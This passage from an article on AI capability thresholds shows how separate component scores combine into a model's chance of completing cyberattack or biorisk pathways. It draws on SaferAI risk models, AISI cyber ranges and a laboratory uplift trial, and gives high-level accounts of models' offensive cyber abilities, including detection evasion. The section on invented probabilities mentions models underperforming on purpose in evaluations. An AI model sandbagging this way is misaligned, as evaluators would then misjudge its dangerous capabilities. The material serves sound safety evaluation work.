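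Multiplying the five scores, as in the geometric mean, gives 0.0772 for model X and 0.0778 for model Y. The averaging and weakest-link rules ranked these models in opposite orders, but under the pathway rule they are almost equal. Each would complete the pathway about once in 13 attempts.

To turn this chance into a distance from the threshold, the evaluator needs a required success rate for the whole pathway. If that rate is 50%, both models are about 42 percentage points short.

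The product also distinguishes X from model Z, which scores 0.10 on all five components and has the same minimum as X. Z would complete the pathway once in 100,000 attempts. Unlike the average or the minimum, the product doesn't depend on how finely the evaluator divides the list. If X's fifth component is really two independent steps at 0.32 each, they still multiply to 0.10.

Small samples are a bigger problem. The product doesn't have the minimum's downward bias, as long as the errors in the scores are independent. But with ten attempts per component, its standard error is about 0.05 for Y and 0.075 for X, and the standard error for X is nearly as large as the estimate.

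### Adding an alternative

Suppose the evaluators discover a tool that completes the fifth stage half the time, whichever model uses it. With the tool, X has a 0.95³ × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.386 chance of completing the whole pathway, and Y has a 0.60⁴ × 0.50 = 0.065 chance. X is now about six times as likely as Y to succeed. Y does better without the tool, since it can complete the fifth stage itself 60% of the time.

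If a model has to commit to one pathway, the evaluator should use the best one. If it can try several, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one succeeds. For K independent pathways, that is:

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K)

However, the two pathways here share their first four stages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) advises calculating shared stages once instead of combining the pathway totals. X's chance of getting through the fifth stage by at least one of the two methods is 1 − 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. Multiplying this by its chance of passing the first four stages gives 0.424.

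| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original pathway | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| Pathway through the tool | 0.386 | 0.065 |
| Best single pathway | 0.386 | 0.078 |
| Either method at the fifth stage | 0.424 | 0.104 |

Combining the totals would have meant assuming that Y could start again from the first stage before trying the second method, which would have given Y 0.138 instead of 0.104.

### When the stages are not independent

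Suppose Maria practises until she succeeds nine times in ten at each of baking, icing and driving. If her failures at all three always fall on the same cakes, 90% of her cakes arrive intact. If no two failures fall on the same cake, 70% do. If the failures are independent, about 73% do.

An evaluator who knows the separate scores s₁ to sₙ, but not how they are related, can calculate the same limits for any pathway:

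max(0, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance of completing the pathway ≤ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The upper limit is the lowest score, which the weakest-link rule uses. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the components' chances of failure.

The limits on the chance of completing the chain are 0 and 0.10 for X, and 0 and 0.60 for Y. The near-tie between the two models therefore depends on assuming independence, and Y could be much more likely than X to complete the chain. The limits are more informative when the scores are high. A model with 0.95 on all five components would complete the pathway between 75% and 95% of the time. X's chance of completing the pathway through the tool is between 0.25 and 0.50.

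A shared cause can make success much more likely than the product of the stage scores. Suppose half of the possible targets are poorly defended, and Y passes each stage 90% of the time against those and 30% of the time against the rest. Y still scores 0.60 on each stage, but its chance of completing the whole chain against a random target is (0.90⁵ + 0.30⁵) / 2 = 0.30, almost four times the product. Each stage that Y passes is evidence that the target is an easy one, so its chance of passing the next stage rises from 0.60 at the first to 0.89 at the fifth.

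Murray and colleagues suggest including a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate factor. Dependence between stages can also lower the chance of success. For example, a model might break in so noisily that defenders are ready for it at the next stage. An evaluator can't tell from the separate scores which effect is larger, so they have to run an end-to-end test.

### Retries

If a model can make ten independent attempts at the whole chain, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰, or about 0.55. This is true of both X and Y.

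The result is very different if the model can attempt each stage up to ten times before moving on. Y's chance of passing a stage is then 1 − 0.40¹⁰, which is almost 1, so it completes the pathway more than 99% of the time. X is also nearly certain to pass its first four stages, but it fails all ten attempts at the fifth 35% of the time, so it completes the pathway about 65% of the time.

This assumes that the model notices each failure and can recover from it. Maria can scrape off runny icing and start again, but she can't retry the drive after dropping the cake in the car park. If half of all failures end the attempt for good, perhaps because they alert a defender, retrying helps much less.

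| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole chain | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ten attempts at the whole chain | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Up to ten attempts at each stage | 0.65 | Over 0.99 |
| Up to ten attempts at each stage, but half of failures are final | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The attempts also have to be independent. A score of 0.10 could mean that X succeeds on one try in ten against any target, or that it always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others. In the second case, retrying the same target doesn't raise the chance of success.

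The number of retries can matter more than any difference between the models' scores. A threshold should therefore specify how many attempts it allows and what happens after a failure. Otherwise, evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

### How much each component matters

X and Y have the same chance of completing the pathway, but X could improve much faster. Birnbaum importance, a measure from reliability engineering, shows why. It is the chance of overall success if a component always worked, minus the chance if it never did. On a single pathway with independent stages, the second number is zero, so a component's importance is the product of all the other scores:

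- X's fifth component: 0.95³ × 0.90 = 0.772
- each of X's three strongest components: 0.95² × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.081
- any of Y's components: 0.60⁴ = 0.130

Multiplying a component's importance by its improvement gives the increase in the whole pathway's chance of success. Raising X's fifth component by ten percentage points would add 7.7 points to X's chance of success, doubling it. The same improvement to one of Y's components would add only 1.3 points to Y's chance. Perfecting one of X's strongest components would add 0.4 points to X's.

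If a developer raised X's fifth component to 0.95 and its fourth by five points, X would complete the pathway 77% of the time. Y would have to improve by 35 points on each of the five components to do as well. A developer who knew only that both models had an 8% chance of completing the pathway might mistakenly be as relaxed about X as about Y.

The measure also accounts for alternatives. When X can fall back on the tool that works half the time, the importance of its own fifth ability drops from 0.772 to 0.386. If the tool always worked, the importance would be zero, and there would be no reason to keep testing that ability. Birnbaum importance doesn't indicate how hard an ability is to improve, though, so an ability can be very important and stay weak for years.

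### Following costs along the chain

Evaluators can also add up the resources each stage requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) do this for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main risk from AI in cybersecurity is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. The need for those resources has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

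One study analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. It divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (studying the target) to achieving the attacker's final goal, and defines a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

To identify the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 historical attacks without AI. On average, preparing the attack tools took 36% of the resources, reconnaissance 19%, and installation 3%. Because the resources for each stage add up rather than multiply, these shares limit how much a model can save an attacker. On these averages, a model that eliminated the resources needed for tool preparation would cut the total by about a third, while one that did the same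 for installation would cut it by only 3%.

The averages can depend heavily on a single case. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 when Rodriguez and colleagues left out the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model from December 2024, on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% for skills such as avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. They judged that the model couldn't yet give attackers breakthrough abilities.

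Rodriguez and colleagues don't multiply the four rates. The result, a chance of about 1 in 1,200, would mean very little because each rate is an average over challenges that range from easy to hard, and the challenges don't form a chain. An evaluator can multiply scores only if each one measures success at the difficulty the pathway requires.

For a skilled group that could eventually complete every stage, the useful measure is how much time and money AI saves. The chance of success is more informative for a novice, who may be unable to complete some stages however much time and money they have. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance of success because time, money and knowledge have to be converted into one unit before anyone can add them.

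### SaferAI's risk models

Murray and his colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply their method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

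The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of passing each stage. A stage is included only if failing it would defeat the attack, and experts estimate the chance of passing it given success at the stage before. Considering only the previous stage is enough if an attacker can't pass a stage without having passed all the earlier ones. Otherwise, the experts would need to consider the whole history of the attack.

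The researchers first estimate each number for attackers without AI, using historical data. They then take a task from a cybersecurity benchmark and ask how likely an attacker would be to get through a given stage using a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for harder tasks shows how the risk would grow as models improve.

Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these were multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times as large as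 the simulated experts'.

The models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages, so the decreases may not be real. The largest increase was for phishing, although neither of the benchmarks behind the estimates tests the ability to deceive people.

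Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible given how few of the inputs anyone has measured. The breakdown by factor is more useful because it shows that none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. A threshold based only on whether an attack succeeds would therefore miss the danger from a model that mainly increases the number of attackers.

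### Estimating the total directly

Forecasters can also skip the stages and estimate the overall risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

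An improvement at one stage could raise the total fivefold by itself only if the chance of passing that stage had been 20% or less, since no chance can exceed 100%. The experts may have thought the chance of passing troubleshooting was that low. They may also have expected the new abilities to help at several stages, or to encourage more people to try. Their total doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so it is little help in deciding which ability to test next.

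The experts were also poor at predicting when the abilities would arrive. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A conditional forecast can still be useful when the date is wrong, because it estimates the risk once the condition is met.

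An improvement in an ability raises the risk only along the pathways that use it. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. They associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the risk of an outbreak. The forecasters may have thought novices accounted for about a quarter of the risk. Multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

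### Invented probabilities

Nobody has measured most of the stage probabilities in these models. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* notes that the data needed to estimate the probability of each stage in the biorisk chain are not available. It rates three stages as having a high chance of success, one as medium and two as low. If high means 0.9, medium 0.5 and low 0.1, the chance of completing the chain is about 1 in 270. If low means 0.01, which is also a reasonable interpretation, the chance falls by a factor of 100, to about 1 in 27,000.

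Comparisons between stages are less sensitive to such choices. Making one of the high stages certain would raise the total by 11% under either interpretation, while raising one of the low stages to medium would multiply it by 5 or 50, depending on the interpretation. An evaluator who doesn't trust the total can still conclude that the low stages deserve more testing.

Murray and colleagues argue that uncertain numbers are worth publishing because they let experts identify exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when a report describes a risk only as "significant". To test whether an expert would notice bad estimates, they secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities with false values and asked a cybersecurity specialist to review all 12. He objected to all three false values. This suggests that specialists can catch large errors in a familiar field, but the test had only one reviewer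 and doesn't show that the other nine values were accurate.

A better solution is to replace judgments with measurements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the SaferAI method, proposes that each measurable step in a pathway could have its own evaluation under realistic conditions.

Even measured scores can share an error. If weak elicitation makes a model score 10% too low at each of five stages, the product of the scores is 41% too low (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Murray and colleagues' risk models leave out the possibility of such underestimates, whether from weak elicitation or from models underperforming on purpose. They expect that it would outweigh every other uncertainty in their risk models if they included it.

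### Omitted pathways

A calculation can include only the pathways that someone has thought of. Statisticians sometimes add a "leak" term for the chance of reaching the outcome by an unlisted pathway. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they haven't included every pathway.

Allowing for unlisted methods can matter a lot when the known pathways are difficult. If X has a 5% chance of succeeding by some unlisted method, its overall chance rises from 0.077 to 1 − 0.95 × 0.923 = 0.123. The 5% is a judgment, but so is assuming zero, which always makes the model look further from the threshold.

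Whole scenarios can also be missing. Murray and colleagues' example categories of attacker, target and method could combine in 560 ways, but the cyber study models nine scenarios. They mostly chose kinds of attack that were already common, and acknowledge that this favours past attacks over new combinations, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. They think this is acceptable for forecasts of about a year, but it is less acceptable for a capability threshold, which is often meant to catch something that hasn't happened before.

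### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, argues that people who break an event into stages and multiply the probabilities often get an answer that is far too low, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. In his main example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by dividing his path into six stages. Six stages at 50% each would give a 1.6% chance, but Trump won.

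Yudkowsky identifies three errors:

- People don't update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump had won the first four, Silver's view of his chances in the fifth should have changed considerably.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

All three mistakes can make an AI model look too far from a threshold. The first is to use Y's separate score of 0.60 for the fifth stage, when its chance of passing that stage after passing the other four is 0.89. The third is easy to make when there are many stages. If an evaluator is reluctant to go above 0.80 for any stage and gives all ten stages that figure, the estimated chance of passing them all is 11%. If the true figure for each is 0.95, the actual chance is 60%.

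In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, who had used one of Kaufman's posts as an example. The post estimated the chance that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. Kaufman says that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had looked for alternative paths and found none likely enough to matter. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough to update on them, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

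Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, by estimating how many will continue at each step. He says these estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. This is only partly reassuring for AI thresholds, because an evaluator may have no record of anyone completing the later stages of a dangerous pathway, whereas a business can count how many people reached each step last month.

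Multiplying conditional probabilities across the stages is always valid, so the errors come from the inputs. Evaluators can reduce these errors by scoring each stage for a model that has already passed the earlier ones, removing unnecessary stages, and allowing probabilities close to 1 where the tests support them.

Estimating the overall probability directly isn't clearly safer than combining estimates for each stage. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single event and don't lower it enough. An evaluator can make both estimates and compare them. If they differ by a factor of ten, at least one is badly wrong, and she can go back through the stages to find the number that is hardest to defend.

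## Checking whether separate abilities work together

On the wedding day, Maria has to start baking early enough for the layers to cool before she ices them. Her separate tests in baking, icing and driving don't measure whether she will think of that. A model's component scores can also be accurate and still give a poor estimate of its chance of completing a pathway. At least four abilities matter only, or mainly, when the model has to do the components in sequence:

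- **Planning.** A component test tells the model which task to do. In the chain, the model has to decide what to do next and how much time to spend on it.
- **Carrying results forward.** Each stage has to produce what the next stage needs, and the model has to keep track of it.
- **Recovering from errors.** A mistake may not show until two stages later, when the model has to work out where it went wrong.
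- **Avoiding detection.** In most separate tests, nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm. In a real attack, defenders may respond.

An end-to-end test covers all four if it includes a person or system that can detect the model. If the model fails, though, the result may not show which ability it lacked.

### The compositionality gap

Language models can fail to combine even two facts. Press and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, for example about celebrities. Even when the models could answer each part separately, they often got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

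Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and 18 kinds of question in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. In one kind, the model has to name the artist who recorded a song ("Heartbreak Hotel", Elvis Presley), give the artist's year of birth (1935), and then give that year when told only the song. They counted how often a model got the combined answer wrong after getting both steps right. The table shows results for four of the 18 kinds.

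| Model | Combined answer wrong, when both steps were right |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 72% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

Larger models did better, but Llama 3 stopped improving between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had smaller gaps than comparable non-reasoning models.

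The experiment shows that a model can have both abilities and still fail to combine them. However, naming a singer's year of birth is very different from completing a dangerous pathway, and these models are no longer among the most capable. The gap is probably much smaller for current agents on questions this easy, because an agent can write down the singer's name and look at it again.

A model may also be able to do a whole task without one of the component abilities it seems to require. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside the models for signs of the middle step, such as the name of a film's director when the question asked for the director's year of birth. Models sometimes gave the right answer with no detectable trace of that step. An evaluator's list of components may therefore not match how a model does the task, and a low score on one component doesn't always rule out success on the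 whole.

### Parts and wholes in cybersecurity

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of two OpenAI models' abilities, both separately and together. The company, which tests models' hacking abilities, gave them short challenges in three areas and long scenarios that required planning, adapting and recovering from failures.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
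| Short challenges: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Multiplying the three short-challenge scores gives 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra, a modest improvement, but success on the long scenarios more than doubled. The product is only a rough comparison because the scenarios don't consist of these particular challenges. Astra may be better at planning and recovery, or the short challenges may have been too easy to show how much its other skills had improved. In either case, an evaluator with only the separate scores would have missed most of the improvement.

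*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 1,148 practice networks, each with three weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in order. The best of the four models tested, Kimi K3, passed the first stage in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. About a quarter of its runs that passed the first stage therefore failed at a later one, compared with nearly half for the weakest model.

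These losses don't show that joining the stages made them harder. Kimi K3 passed each later stage it reached about 87% of the time, higher than its 73.8% on the first. With an 87% pass rate at each of two stages, about a quarter of the runs would fail even if joining the stages added no difficulty.

The way Jiang and colleagues built the networks is better evidence that linking stages together causes failures. An AI agent had already exploited every weakness separately. In one experiment, they combined these weaknesses into 200 chains, after checking that each stage gave the attacker what the next one required. The network ran properly in 190 cases. An agent with working instructions for every stage completed only 89 of the chains on its first attempt.

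In 24 cases, the stages were incompatible. For example, a network may block a connection that was available in the separate test. The other 77 failures came from how the agent carried out the attack. The agent succeeded in 14 of these when given only extra time, and in 31 when it retried with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Many of the failures therefore came from poor error recovery, even though the agent had instructions for each stage.

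Success also depended on whether each stage fit the next. When Jiang and colleagues joined weaknesses at random, 4% of the chains worked, compared with 43.5% when they first checked that each stage supplied the kind of access the next one needed.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or models can practise attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

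AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Other runs soon completed the range. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in its first reported results, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range on average, as The Decoder reported from AISI's chart.

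Mythos Preview scored higher on tests of separate abilities than on the range. It completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests every time, although each would take an expert at least eight hours. Multiplying those perfect scores would have predicted a 100% chance of finishing the range.

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and a run ends at the first failure. If the model passes each step with probability p, it finishes the range with probability p³². The average number of steps it completes is p + p² + … + p³².

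| Success on each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Finishing 3 runs in 10 therefore implies 96.3% success on each step, and finishing 6 in 10 implies 98.4%. A component test with ten attempts could hardly distinguish these rates, even though the higher one doubles the chance of completing the whole chain. The model would pass all ten attempts 69% of the time at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one.

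This simple calculation doesn't fit Mythos Preview's April results well. It predicts an average of about 18 steps, but the model averaged 22. Three runs reached step 32, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged almost 18 steps, compared with a prediction of about 12.

A single hard step would fit better. If the model always completed the first 18 steps, passed step 19 in 30% of attempts, and completed all 32 steps whenever it passed step 19, it would average 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2 steps.

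Ten runs are too few to rule out the steps being equally hard, because chance could easily move the average by three or four steps. But Opus 4.6's results also suggest otherwise. It averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. If the steps were equally hard, a model with that average would finish about 22% of runs, and would have less than a one in ten chance of finishing none of ten. The range probably has a few steps that are much harder than the rest, and testing those would be more useful than improving the estimate of the average step.

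The model can also keep trying after a mistake until it reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so some runs may have gone unfinished more because of the limit than because the model lacked an ability.

### A component hidden behind another

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking control systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too.

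Skill with control systems was therefore a hidden component, one that the chain requires but the test can't measure because the model fails before reaching it. The April result was compatible with any level of that skill. An evaluator who recorded the skill as zero would have concluded that the model lacked two abilities when it might have lacked only one.

Weeks later, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it must have got through the control-system part at least three times. The April version may already have had much of the skill needed for that part, and AISI could have checked by starting that version at the control system.

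Evaluators may know where a model stopped but not why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, with earlier Claude models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI notes that the stall could mean that GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for a particular step, or that it couldn't sustain a long plan. A tester could tell which by giving the model only that step, from a fresh start. If the model passes, the problem is probably the length of the chain or something carried over from the earlier steps.

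### What the ranges leave out

Neither of these ranges had active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts, so a model could finish without being able to avoid detection. This omission is serious because evasion was the weakest of the three skills in Irregular's short challenges and hardly improved from one model to the next. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

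AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with stronger security, including automated protection on its machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, unlike with The Last Ones, AISI did not deliberately plant a route through Zero Energy.

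In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range had taken five months to design and build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

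The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A list of hacking skills might well leave out the ability to do original research during an attack, so testing each skill separately could have missed this ability, which the end-to-end test revealed.

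Two components were still largely untested. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The other was getting into the network. A configuration error by AISI let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the network's edge, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do from inside such a network, but weaker evidence about an attack that starts outside.

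### A laboratory trial with a rare endpoint

End-to-end tests are harder to run when a person has to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

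The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The models looked more helpful on individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a moderate hindrance or a large benefit.

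An outcome that requires several successes is rare even when each success is fairly common. If 40% of people pass each of three independent tasks, only 6.4% pass all three. The comparison between the two groups then depends on very few people, in this case nine out of 153.

Doubling the odds of completing the core tasks would have raised the number of successes in the group using the models from about five people to nine or ten, or about 12% of the group. But chance alone would commonly change the difference between the groups by three or four people. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed.

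The main result is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The measured ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction in completions and more than twice as many.

Evaluators also cannot predict the effect on the whole by multiplying the typical effect on each task. If the models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three tasks, the combined effect would be about 2.9 (1.42³), and 19% of the AI group would be expected to complete the core tasks. The models' help was uneven across tasks. In cell culture, the success rate was 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without them, though this difference could be due to chance. In cloning, slightly fewer people succeeded with the models, which often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

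Cell culture was also the task novices already did best. If its success rate rose by a quarter and nothing else changed, the share of novices completing all three tasks would rise only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of this size.

Hong and colleagues learned more by measuring partial progress. They divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Still, they suggest that the models helped people start tasks and get further, even if they didn't help them finish.

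The trial also tested whether a novice can use the model well, which question-and-answer benchmarks leave out. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For a threshold about helping novices, using the model well is also one of the required abilities, although it belongs partly to the person.

Even this trial did not test a complete project, which would have needed more abilities and more handovers. The tasks were separate, the cloning was simpler than in real projects, and the researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in cloning.

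### Testing the joins

Evaluators can find out whether a model's abilities work together in four steps:

1. Test each component from a fresh start.
2. Test neighbouring components in pairs, with the model using its own output from the first as the starting point for the second.
3. Test the whole chain, recording how far each run gets and why it stops.
4. Supply the component that seems to be missing, and run the chain again.

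At each step, the evaluator compares the result with the one predicted from the separate scores, assuming the abilities succeed or fail independently. Suppose Maria practises many times and succeeds at her usual rates of 90% for baking, 50% for icing and 90% for driving.

| Test | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bake, then ice | 45% | 30% |
| Ice, then drive | 45% | 45% |
| Bake, ice and drive | 41% | 27% |
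| Ice and drive, with cool layers supplied | 45% | 45% |

Maria falls short when she ices a cake she has just baked, but not when someone gives her cool layers. The problem is in moving from baking to icing. Practising on cool cakes wouldn't fix it, but leaving more time between the two tasks might.

If every pair had matched its prediction but the whole chain had gone worse than predicted, the evaluator would look for a problem that builds up over the chain, such as poor planning, a limited budget or attention from defenders. If the whole chain had gone better than predicted, the model might have found another pathway or recovered from failures that would have ended a separate test.

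Testing pairs takes fairly little work, since a chain of five components has only four neighbouring pairs. Whole-chain tests take more work, so evaluators may run only a few. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be up to about 28%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. Recording how far each run gets makes a small number of runs more informative.

Evaluators can see how much of a task's difficulty comes from one component by supplying that component to the model. Kimi K3 completed 20.1% of the chains when Jiang and colleagues gave it only its objective and a map of the network, and 55.7% when they also told it which services were running, their known weaknesses and the necessary login details. Finding that information was a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed on almost half of the chains after receiving it. AISI plans a similar comparison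 for Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

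## Turning a distance into a time estimate

To estimate when models will reach a threshold, an evaluator forecasts a crossing date for each component and then combines the dates.

A pathway is complete only when its last component crosses, so the pathway's crossing date is the latest of its components' dates. One complete pathway is enough for the threshold, so the threshold's crossing date is that of the earliest pathway. (This assumes that new models keep the abilities of older ones. If they don't, the evaluator needs the first date on which one model has all of a pathway's components.)

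Suppose Maria expects to bake well enough by March, drive well enough by April and ice well enough by July. She can then supply a wedding cake in July. If a shop in town starts selling iced wedding cakes in May, she can buy one and drive it to the venue, so the date becomes May.

### Merge bias

The calculation is harder when the dates are uncertain. Suppose a pathway has five components, and each is equally likely to cross its threshold at any time in the next 24 months, independently of the others. Each component's expected date is 12 months from now, but the last crossing is expected at 20 months. (With n such components, the last crossing comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the period, here 5/6 of 24 months.) The chance that all five have crossed by month 12 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

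Project managers call this effect merge bias, because it arises where parallel lines of work merge. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. On one US Coast Guard ship, 57 lines of work converged on a single milestone.

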